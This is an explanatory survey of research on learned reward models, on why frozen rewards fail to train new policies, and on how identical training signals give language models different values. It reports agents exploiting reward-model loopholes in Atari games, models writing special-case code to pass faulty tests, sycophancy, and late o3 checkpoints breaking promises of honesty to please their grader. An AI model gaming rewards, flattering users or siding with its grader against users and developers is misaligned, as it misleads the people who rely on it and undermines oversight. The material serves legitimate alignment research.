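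Ni and colleagues also show how to reuse a learned reward without trusting it. They learned a reward that encourages an agent to spread out over a room, then used it as a potential in a new task with a hard-to-find goal and distracting rewards along the way. The agent performed poorly without this potential and much better with it over a wide range of settings. Because the learned reward entered only as a potential, inaccuracies in it could slow learning or mislead an imperfect learner, but they could not change which policy was best.

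### Success and failure instead of expert and agent

*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) keeps the discriminator but trains it to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, rather than the agent's behaviour from the expert's. Successes remain distinguishable from failures even as the agent improves and its behaviour becomes more like the expert's. The method also stores old attempts, so the discriminator still has failures to train on after the agent stops producing them.

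*DrS* divides a task into stages and trains one discriminator for each. To open a cabinet door, for example, the robot must grasp the handle, pull the door far enough, and let it come to rest. The discriminator for stage k compares attempts that got past that stage with attempts that did not. The reward is

R(s′) = k + ⅓ tanh(D_k(s′))

where k is the current stage and D_k is the output of its discriminator. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, every situation in stage 2 earns between 1⅔ and 2⅓, and every situation in stage 3 earns more than that. The agent can't gain by lingering in an early stage that happens to have a generous discriminator.

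In *DrS*, Mu and colleagues learned rewards on one set of objects, froze them, and used them to train new agents on other objects. They learned the reward for picking up and placing things on 74 objects and tested it on about 1,600. For turning taps, they learned on 10 taps and tested on 50, and for opening cabinets, they learned on 4 doors and tested on 6. In all three tasks, the new agents learned better with the frozen rewards than with a reward given only for reaching each stage. In the pick-and-place and tap tasks, they did about as well as agents trained on rewards engineers wrote by hand. The handwritten reward for cabinet doors took more than a month and over 100 lines of code, while *DrS* needed two yes-or-no conditions.

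They also tested two weaker versions on the pick-and-place tasks. One used GAIL's discriminator, with the stage rewards added when training the new agents. The other separated success from failure but had no stages. By the end of joint training, the original agents succeeded about as often with these versions as with the full method. But when the researchers froze the rewards and used them to train new agents, both versions failed. An agent's success in joint training therefore did not show whether the reward could be reused.

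The uninformative discriminator can explain GAIL's failure but not the other reward's, because successful and failed attempts can still be told apart. Mu and colleagues argue that a good reward is easier to learn for a short stage than for a whole task. When the reward and the agent were trained together, the reward could adapt to the agent's current difficulties, which probably hid the reward's weakness. The test also changed both the agent and the objects, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Training new agents on the original 74 objects would separate the two effects.

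### A reward that responds to the agent's history

*DrS* and *f-IRL* learn rewards from successes or demonstrations. Another approach is to search directly for the reward that helps new agents learn best. In the optimal reward problem, which Singh and colleagues posed in 2009, the task has its own extrinsic reward, but the agent trains on a separate intrinsic reward. The designer chooses the intrinsic reward's parameters η to maximise

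J(η) = E[G_life]

where G_life is the extrinsic reward an agent collects over its whole lifetime, from random starting weights to the end of training. The average is over many new agents and many tasks. An intrinsic reward that works only for one partly trained agent scores badly.

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, solved this problem with gradient descent in small grid worlds. They followed the reward's effect through only five policy updates at a time, which would normally cause short-horizon bias. They countered this bias with a second network that estimated how much extrinsic reward the agent would collect over the rest of its lifetime.

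In one of these worlds, objects A, B and C had hidden values that were redrawn for each lifetime of 50 episodes. A was worth between −1 and 1, B at most 0, and C at least 0. The learned reward led new agents to avoid B, try A and C in the first few episodes, and then keep returning to whichever was worth more. This was close to the best strategy the researchers could design by hand. In another world, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalise the agent's current habit, which made its choices more varied and helped it adapt.

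The researchers then gave the frozen reward to agents unlike the ones it was trained with. Some had the effects of their movement commands reversed, and others could also move diagonally. A third group learned by Q-learning, whereas the original agents had used an actor-critic method, which adjusts the policy directly. The reward helped all three groups. The researchers also tested policies from two methods designed for quick adaptation to new tasks. These policies did badly with reversed commands, and there was no clear way to use them with extra actions or a different learning algorithm.

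When the agent stayed the same, transferring a policy could work better than transferring a learned reward. RL², one of the two policy-transfer methods, outperformed the learned reward because its agents could already move around, while agents given the learned reward started from random behaviour.

Zheng and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a reward captures what an agent should do, while a policy captures how to do it. The learned reward worked with new actions because it responds to changes in the agent's situation rather than to the actions that caused them. But this reward also contains a good deal of "how", such as which objects to try first and when to stop exploring. A designer who only wanted to state the goal would leave out these instructions for learning.

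The reward can guide the agent in this way because its input is the agent's entire history, including every earlier episode. When the researchers limited the input to the current step, performance dropped sharply. The frozen reward therefore contains part of the training path, much as learned update rules include their own way of adapting. Unlike a recorded schedule, it depends on what each new agent has done, so an agent that finds the better object late still gets the right guidance. This dependence on history also makes the reward harder to inspect. Going to C may earn a high reward in the second episode and a low one in the tenth, so nobody can tell which actions earn a high reward without specifying what the agent has already tried.

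## Preference reward models used to train a second policy

Reward models resemble how developers shape the values of language models more closely than the signals in the earlier sections do. Adversarial imitation leaves a discriminator that is uninformative once the agent succeeds. A reward model doesn't have this defect, because it is trained on comparisons between two attempts at a task, and good attempts still differ from bad ones at the end of training. So a second policy could in principle learn from the finished reward model, but in practice it often fails.

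### What a comparison determines

The formula from the first section depends only on the difference between the two total rewards:

P(stretch 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

If the two totals are equal, the reward model gives each stretch a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring stretch a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the judge's choice. Training therefore raises the preferred stretch's total relative to the other's. Adding the same amount to both totals doesn't change P or the loss.

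Suppose every stretch in the data has a true total between 90 and 100. The reward model can learn to tell 92 from 98. But the loss does not depend on how the model scores behaviour worth 5 or 20, so the model may rank behaviour worth 5 above behaviour worth 20, or even 98.

Each round of training adds comparisons between stretches of the first policy's current behaviour, so the finished reward model has learned from what that policy did during training.

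### Better runners, worse rewards

McKinney and colleagues call the first policy the sampler and a policy trained from scratch on the frozen reward a relearner. The running robot from the first section was the half-cheetah, which earns reward for forward speed and loses a little for effort. A program with access to the true reward made 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. Between rounds the sampler trained for 20,000 steps in the smallest setting and 160,000 in the largest, for totals of 1 million and 8 million steps. For each setting the researchers learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each, using the same algorithm as for the sampler.

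As the first section described, more practice produced better samplers but reward models that were worse for training relearners. The 1-million-step data covered running from poor to good, but the 8-million-step samplers presumably ran poorly only in the first few rounds. Their data resembled the example with totals between 90 and 100, but a relearner starts far below 90.

Most earlier work judged reward-learning methods by the sampler's score, which here pointed in the wrong direction.

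The pattern did not appear in a 10-by-10 grid where the agent earned 10 for reaching a corner. When the sampler trained for more than 400,000 steps, the learned reward moved further from the true one, on a measure that ignores shaping and scale. But the relearners did just as well, which shows that a reward can become less accurate overall without becoming less useful. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world the sampler either finds the best policy for the current reward in every round or fails altogether, so gradual decline is unlikely.

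### The room outside

A second grid world shows more directly what can go wrong. It has two rooms, separated by a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. Samplers mostly stayed there, so the data contained few comparisons from the outside room. The reward network still gave every cell a score, but its scores for the outside room were largely accidental, and some were higher than any in the inside room.

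With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, earning true rewards near zero. McKinney and colleagues then used the average of five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons. With this change, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers' performance hardly changed.

Averaging helps because the networks make different mistakes. If the errors in 200 outside cells were independent and equally spread, the largest error would typically be about 2.7 standard deviations above average for one network, and about 1.2 of those same standard deviations for the mean of five networks. The ensemble has no more information about the outside room than a single network, but a false peak there is less likely to exceed the real reward inside.

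The researchers calculated each relearner's policy in these grids directly, as the best policy for the frozen reward with a small allowance for varied choices, rather than training it by trial and error. Starting weights, luck and order of experience therefore had no effect on the relearners. When one settled outside, it was because the reward model scored that behaviour highest. In those runs the learned reward differed from the intended objective, and the sampler had done well only because it rarely went where the reward was wrong.

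McKinney and colleagues warn that their environments and true rewards are simple, and that the remedies that worked, using ensembles and training the sampler less, may not work at larger scale. They also leave open whether the same mechanism explains failures in harder tasks.

### The Atari forerunner

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) studied one of those harder tasks in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine video games with demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, most of which a program made using the game score. They then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent on it.

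A new agent trained on a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained jointly with the reward model, even though it should have learned more easily without the model's early mistakes. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. As training went on, its learned reward rose while its game score collapsed, because it had found loopholes in the reward model.

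Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation of this kind only when they froze the reward model. In joint training, when the agent exploits a loophole, the judge marks that behaviour down and the next reward model stops rewarding it. Joint training worked well because of this continuing correction. A frozen reward model keeps the corrections already made, but the judge can no longer correct it when the agent finds a new loophole.

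The reward models for these three games favoured the wrong behaviour, by the test in the first section. The half-cheetah result is less clear, because McKinney and colleagues report the true reward its relearners earned, which would be low whether a policy found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly or never learned to run.

The repaired rewards in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* mostly passed the reuse test. A person writes each reward by hand, and the comparisons train only a correction to it. The loss keeps the correction close to zero where the handwritten reward already ranks two attempts correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the loss favours lowering the score of the worse attempt over raising the score of the better one. Behaviour that nobody compared therefore probably stays close to its handwritten score, whereas a reward learned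 from scratch has no handwritten score to start from.

### Low error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a developer can rule out such failures by checking the reward model's error only if that error is extremely small. The paper measures the trained policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. The reward model's error is its average distance from the true reward on the training distribution D, as a share of the true reward's range.

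If D includes every combination of situation and action, regret stays below a limit L whenever the error is less than

((1 − γ)/√2) × (range of J / range of R) × (smallest probability in D) × L

R is the true reward, J is the total discounted reward a policy can earn, and γ is the discount factor. The range of J is at most the range of R divided by 1 − γ, so the error must be below about 0.7 times the smallest probability times L. With a million combinations, the rarest has a probability of at most one in a million, so keeping regret below 0.1 requires an average error below about 0.00000007 of the reward's range. The bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof would not relax this requirement much.

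With a more realistic permitted error of 1%, a bad policy can be optimal for a reward model that passes the check. If the policy stays entirely within behaviour that makes up 0.5% of the training data, a reward model can give that behaviour the highest possible reward and be perfect everywhere else, so its average error is at most 0.5%. When there are a hundred or more bad policies with no behaviour in common, the behaviour of at least one must make up 1% of the data or less, so no choice of data is safe.

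In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers. The same harmful answer can be written in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some styles will be almost absent from the data. The reward model could score one of these rare styles highly with no visible increase in error. The paper proves a similar result for the usual way of training language models, which adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The comparisons there use answers from the starting model, which gives most possible answers a tiny probability.

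These worst-case results show that a bad reward model can pass the check, but they don't estimate how often training produces one, and Fluri expects deep learning to do better than the worst case. They also concern policies that fully optimise the learned reward. A real policy stops earlier and may never find the behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Whether it does depends on where it starts and what it tries, so the same flawed reward model can train one policy well and another badly.

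### Accurate judges that teach badly

Even without a false peak, a reward model can fail to improve a new policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies low variance in the rewards given to the policy's own answers as a cause. In the toy model from the first section, each action's score rises in proportion to its advantage over the average reward. If all the answers a policy is likely to give earn nearly the same reward, their advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

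Suppose a reward model gives 1 to one excellent answer and 0 to all others. If a policy gives that answer with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p). A policy that gives it 30% of the time has a variance of 0.21 and learns quickly, while one that gives it 0.1% of the time has a variance of about 0.001 and may take far too long to improve. The second policy would learn better from a different reward model that favours a good answer it already gives fairly often. Razin and colleagues prove a theorem of this form. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one.

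They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters from the Pythia family, using a strong existing reward model as the true standard. They trained five reward models with different shares of comparisons from the policy's own answers, the rest coming from a public dataset. They also made a sixth by flattening the true reward, so that it ranked every pair correctly but with small gaps. Four of these signals and the true reward compare as follows:

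| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened reward raised the true score much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned rewards worked better than the true reward. With longer training, though, policies trained on a learned reward stopped improving sooner than those trained on the true reward, and sometimes got worse. High variance alone doesn't guarantee an effective reward either. In tests of four public reward models on several language models, the one with the highest variance was too inaccurate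 to be the most effective, and the best of the four differed between Pythia and Llama policies.

Low variance slows training. With unlimited training, the flattened reward would probably do very well, but developers usually stop after a few passes through the data, so in practice how good a reward is depends partly on the starting policy.

### Mismatched relatives

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model's training history can have a large effect on the policy it trains, even when the two models are closely related. The study used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 that started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models built on the same line of models and trained on similar prompts raised that average to around 60. Their own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5 but made little difference.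 Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which has the same pretrained base as Tulu but different post-training, did much worse. Some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark hardly improved the policy.

This problem did not appear when the reward models were only used to choose between answers. In another test, the same language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. Training, unlike selection, changes the policy and moves it towards new answers. The mismatched reward models may have overrated some of those answers, or given rewards that varied too little for the policy to learn from. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a good reward model's training recipe to train their own version, instead of using the finished model.

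How long a policy keeps improving can also depend on its size. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, then used the frozen judges to train other models, the policies, to write. A larger model served as the reference for quality. With one judge that reasons before giving its verdict, policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their peak when training ended after about 460 steps. A policy with 4 billion parameters peaked at around step 320, and one with 8 billion at around step 130, after which quality declined. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though the study did not establish the cause. Raychev and colleagues also compared versions of this judge from different points in its training. A version that agreed with the reference on 79.2% of pairs produced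 better policies than a later version that agreed on 82.3%.

A reward model has its own training path, which can affect the answers it scores highly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) tested ten leading reward models by having them score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama tended to give higher scores to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

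To find out whether the preference data caused this, the researchers trained reward models from both base models on identical comparisons with identical settings. In a run on 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models was widest early on and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In other runs, about 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

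Training with the same loss and data therefore produced rewards with different values, because the starting weights differed. The likely reason is the same as in the two-room grid. Preference data seldom bear on whether freedom is greater than love, so the reward model keeps the base model's leanings on such questions. Christian and colleagues measured scores only for single words, and how far a language model trained on such a reward would adopt the difference remains untested. Still, a published set of human comparisons does not fully specify a reward.

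### Rewards that keep up with the policy

Much recent work updates the reward model during policy training instead of keeping it fixed. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) attributes exploitation to policies drifting away from the data their reward model learned from, and updates the two together. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) also updates both, alternating between them. It tested updating the policy directly from comparisons too, which worked better than training on a fixed batch of feedback but was not competitive with the version that used a reward model. A reward model can be very useful during joint training even if it could not be reused to train another policy, which fits McKinney and colleagues' view of it as an aid to learning a policy.

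*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model, so that its scores shift as the policy changes. A second policy would have different activations, so training it with the same reward model would probably require retraining at least the part that takes them as input. Even without this design, fitting a reward model to one policy can make it less general. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), retraining on a policy's own checked captions made the reward model better at choosing among that policy's captions but worse on a general benchmark.

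*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) is a clear counterexample. It calibrated a judge so that its reward estimates the probability that an answer is correct, then used the judge to train a policy whose answers were not used in the calibration. Across 25,600 answers per run, the estimates were off by 7.4 percentage points on average, about half the error of a more conventional judge. The gap between reward and actual correctness stayed flat as the policy changed, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. However, the questions had definite answers, and what counts as correct does not depend on which policy is answering.

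### Telling the two explanations apart

When a second policy fails, either the learned reward was never the intended objective, or it was adequate but only a learner on the first policy's path could use it. Three experiments would give different results in the two cases:

| Experiment | The reward misdescribes the aim | The reward suits only one path |
|---|---|---|
| Score the new policy on the frozen reward | High, despite a low true score | Low, like the true score |
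| Keep training the first policy on the frozen reward | It eventually gets worse too | It stays good |
| Start a new policy from a halfway checkpoint of the first | It eventually fails | It succeeds |

The second experiment matters most for the Atari results, because the original agents trained on the final reward model only briefly, while the new agents trained on it for 50 million steps. If the original agents had also collapsed after another 50 million steps, the reward would have been bad for both groups, and joint training would have ended before the problem appeared.

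The two-room grid and the three Atari games favour the first explanation, and Fluri and colleagues' theorem shows why low error on the comparisons is not a safeguard. Razin and colleagues' flattened reward gives a correct ranking that a particular learner can't use efficiently. The test in the first row of the table would largely settle the question for the half-cheetah and the mismatched Llama relatives. Schedule replay would also help with the half-cheetah, since each run produces only 50 small reward networks. If relearners succeeded with the whole sequence, the early networks must have contained guidance on clumsy running that the last one had lost.

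All these experiments require a true standard that is independent of the reward. Robots have measured speed, games have scores and mathematics questions have answer keys. For story quality, Raychev and colleagues had to use another trained model as the reference. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the writer's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. They also showed a different judge 80 pairs of stories from writers trained by their two types of judge. It preferred the story from the type of writer that the reference model favoured in only 42 pairs. A failed reuse test is hard to interpret when the standard may miss the same flaws as the reward, and a standard for values is even harder to find than one for stories.

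## Language models that learn different values from the same training signal

Researchers can't measure a language model's values directly, but they can measure its behaviour, such as how often it cheats on a test, flatters a user or breaks a promise. In several recent experiments, these rates changed a great deal while the labels or rewards stayed the same.

### Honest answers that taught cheating

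In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems and the tests the code should pass. One test in each problem was wrong. For example, a problem about finding the smallest of three numbers gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. To pass every test, the model had to hack, which here meant writing special code for the faulty case.

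The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's request, telling it to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. With this prompt, the model hacked in 28% of its answers. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem and kept only honest ones, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples in two ways. Standard training kept the system prompt, and "re-contextualised" training left it out. On new problems of the same kind, standard training reduced hacking, while re-contextualised training increased it significantly.

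The examples included the model's reasoning as well as its code. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In the problem about three numbers, the model considered a workaround for the faulty test before writing an honest solution.

Fine-tuning lowers −log p(example | prompt), where p is the probability the model gives to the example. If an example is already likely, this loss is small and the weights barely change. GPT-4o-mini usually wrote honest code anyway, so training on the code changed it little. Reasoning about how to get past the tests was much less common without the system prompt, so training on it had more effect. One reader of the post proposed a similar explanation.

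It also fits the results when the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often from the start, so the honest code was what was unusual for them. This doesn't prove that the models ended up far apart, since a model that starts high and one that starts low can end up at similar rates. But in every model, re-contextualised training led to more hacking than standard training. The effect therefore can't come only from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from the outputs of a closely related model even when those outputs look harmless.

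Azarbal and colleagues found that re-contextualised training on honest answers produced nearly as much hacking as standard training on hacks alone. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because standard training kept the prompt that asked for hacks, which limits what a model learns from the hacks. The researchers also did not train on the code without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning was responsible for the effect. They tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They think the effect is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

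Faulty data is a simpler cause. Using a test environment called Countdown-Code, Wang (2026) found that models can learn to hack during fine-tuning even if only a small fraction of the examples contain hacks. But Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that filtering out bad examples often works surprisingly poorly.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

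Inoculation prompting uses the same effect in the opposite direction. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) start with training data that contains an unwanted behaviour and change the prompts to ask for it. For example, if some of the code in the data works only on the supplied tests, they add a request for such code to the prompt. When they remove the request after training, the model shows less of the behaviour than it would have after ordinary training on the same answers. It still learns the skills the data was meant to teach.

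Suppose a model writes such code 1% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 30% of the time with a prompt that requests it. The loss on an example of the code is −log 0.01 = 4.6 with the ordinary prompt and −log 0.3 = 1.2 with the request. With the request, the model needs to change much less to fit the example, and some of that change may be in how it follows this kind of instruction. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that elicit the behaviour more strongly before training also inoculate better, as this explanation would predict.

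Inoculation has also reduced emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in many other situations. The standard example is training on code with hidden security flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on such code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every example, using eight random seeds. The models still behaved badly under several other system prompts, including a benign one.

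The trait had therefore become tied to certain contexts, and the training prompt had affected which ones. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats this as a security problem, because anyone who uses the training prompt, or a similar one, may bring the behaviour back.

### Documents read before fine-tuning

Midtraining is an extra stage of training on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. Li and colleagues showed in 2026 that midtraining on descriptions of values can change how a model generalises from later fine-tuning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines this effect in controlled settings, using models with roughly 10 to 100 billion parameters and 10 million to 1 billion tokens of documents (a token is a word or part of one).

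In one experiment, the researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens about a set of principles called the Charter. They then fine-tuned it on examples in which following the Charter and maximising profit always led to the same action. After this fine-tuning, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time.

The fine-tuning examples can't have taught the model to prefer the Charter to profit, because both motives fit them perfectly. As in the two-weight model, the starting weights determined which of the equally well-fitting solutions training reached, and here the documents had changed those weights.

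Midtraining was less effective, however, when neither the documents nor the fine-tuning data contained direct examples of the wanted behaviour. It could also lose effectiveness while the model still stated the midtrained motives when asked, so asking a model about its values is a poor way to check whether midtraining has worked.

### Agreement as an objective

Consistency training needs no labels. It trains a model to give similar outputs when someone rephrases a question, adds a misleading cue or samples the answer in another way. One version takes the model's own answer to a plain question and trains the model to give the same answer when the question includes a cue, such as the user's mistaken opinion. Another version trains the model's internal activations to match with and without the cue.

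The loss measures only how closely a model's answers match with and without a stated user opinion, so two models can both reach a perfect score while flattering users at different rates. Suppose one model flatters the user in 5% of its answers to plain questions and 60% of its answers when the user states an opinion. Training the second case to match the first brings the 60% down to 5%. If another model flatters in 80% of its answers to plain questions, the same training moves its rate when the user states an opinion towards 80%.

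Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods at the UK AI Security Institute. They used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and first gave each a fault through fine-tuning. To produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, they trained models to confirm correct answers to arithmetic problems, then tested them on incorrect ones. The table shows how often the fault became less common across all the methods, and the average change with the method that matches activations:

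| Fault | Runs in which it decreased | Change with matched activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points |
| Reliance on a misleading cue in reviews | 50% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points |

The effect of consistency training on sycophancy depended heavily on the starting model. The training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama 3.1 base models that had been made sycophantic, but lowered it by 0.2 points in the Instruct versions, which had already been post-trained. Earlier work found that the two methods in the example above reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani point out that those experiments began with ordinary models, whose answers to plain questions were usually not sycophantic.

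They suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that take much the same form every time and weakens those that vary. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacks differed widely from one answer to the next. The training answers from a small and a large model differed about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy.

Even without a consistency method, training four of the models on one of their own answers to each question reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs, by 7.1 points on average. This training barely changed sycophancy (−0.7 points), whereas a method in which the model revises its own drafts raised it by 7.8 points. Africa and Mani conclude that training on self-generated answers weakens the more fragile faults, and that the way a method selects or revises those answers strengthens sycophancy.

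How well the training answers suited the model being trained also mattered. In a reward-hacking test with an 8-billion-parameter model, replacing up to half of the training answers with answers from the original Instruct model of the same size reduced hacking further, but using answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model made the training less effective.

### Policies that write their own training data

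In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers that the reward scores, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the examples are fixed. If the model never tries an approach, the reward can't strengthen that approach, however good it is. Behaviors that are common early on appear in most of the training data, and once training has strengthened them, they appear in even more of it in the next round. A small difference between two starting models can therefore grow even when the reward is identical.

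Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how a trait spreads during this process. Let s be a score for how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability. The average trait before the step is E[s], where E is the average over the model's answers. After the step it is E[ωs]. Probabilities still add up to 1, so the average of ω is 1, and the change is

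E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

A trait becomes more common in a model's answers if the answers that gain probability tend to show it, even if the reward doesn't depend on the trait. This is the selection term of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. The equation also has a second term for traits that can change while the answer stays the same, such as a pattern of activity inside the network.

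Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions that come with a hint. It copies the hint in 20% of its answers and calculates in the other 80%, and half of its calculations are right. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the hints are right 90% of the time, the average reward is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

Copying therefore has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.58 = 0.32, and calculating has one of −0.08. Let a training step multiply the probability of each kind of answer by 1 plus half its advantage, which is 1.16 for copying and 0.96 for calculating. The share of copied answers rises from 20% to 23.2%, and the covariance gives the same result:

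0.2 × 1.16 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.032

If the hints are right only 10% of the time, copying has an advantage of −0.32 and its share falls to 16.8%. The reward is for correctness in both cases.

Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They kept the reward identical in every run but varied the trait's correlation with good actions. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints that were right between 10% and 90% of the time. They measured sycophancy by comparing how often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint gave that answer and when it gave a different wrong one. The changes they calculated from the covariance closely matched those they measured directly.

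This equation explains a step after it has happened, since calculating ω requires the model from both before and after. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related formula to forecast how behaviours will change from the checkpoint at which supervised fine-tuning ends. The training method draws several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards with the group's average. If a behaviour appears in a share p of answers and their average advantage is Ā, then in each batch

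gain in log-weight = c × p × Ā

where a higher log-weight makes the behaviour more likely and c is a constant for the training recipe. With accurate hints, copying gains about eight times as much per batch if it starts at 20% of answers instead of 2%.

The report's researchers found that the share of answers showing a behaviour could change dramatically during reinforcement learning, and that they could predict the change better by combining the behaviour's initial share with its advantage under the reward. They compared predicted and actual gains across 318 post-training runs. If such forecasts hold up, the training path matters in a measurable way, and developers could use the starting model and the reward to estimate which behaviours will become more common. For this reason, Geodesic makes the starting model a research target and calls it the "pre-RL alignment checkpoint".

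### Siding with the grader

Training might strengthen reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) proposes Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical account of how training pressures change a model's traits. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

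The formula from the Beam report illustrates why. Suppose each environment has its own useful trick, which appears in 10% of answers there, while reward-seeking appears in 0.5% of answers everywhere and earns the same reward. With two environments, each trick makes up 5% of all answers, and each batch strengthens it ten times as much as reward-seeking. With 100 environments, each trick makes up 0.1% of all answers, and each batch strengthens reward-seeking five times as much as each trick. This assumes that a single tendency drives reward-seeking everywhere, so that success in one environment strengthens it in the others. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, a log-log plot of the variety needed for reward-seeking to take over against the starting probability of reward-seeking is roughly a straight line.

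Reward-seeking is difficult to measure because a model that seeks its grader's approval and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune two copies of a checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set reverses these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows how much the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

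They applied this to checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promised to be honest and then had to break the promise to complete a coding task:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
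| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The researchers also used documents about harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, so training had specifically increased the grader's influence rather than just making the model more responsive to documents.

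In a separate test, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to hack rewards shifted its behaviour towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The o3 checkpoints show how one run changed over time, but not whether a second run on the same rewards would have changed in the same way. If it would have, the objective and the procedure reliably lead to reward-seeking, and the problem is what the rewards fail to distinguish. If not, the cause may be chance early in training or the starting weights.

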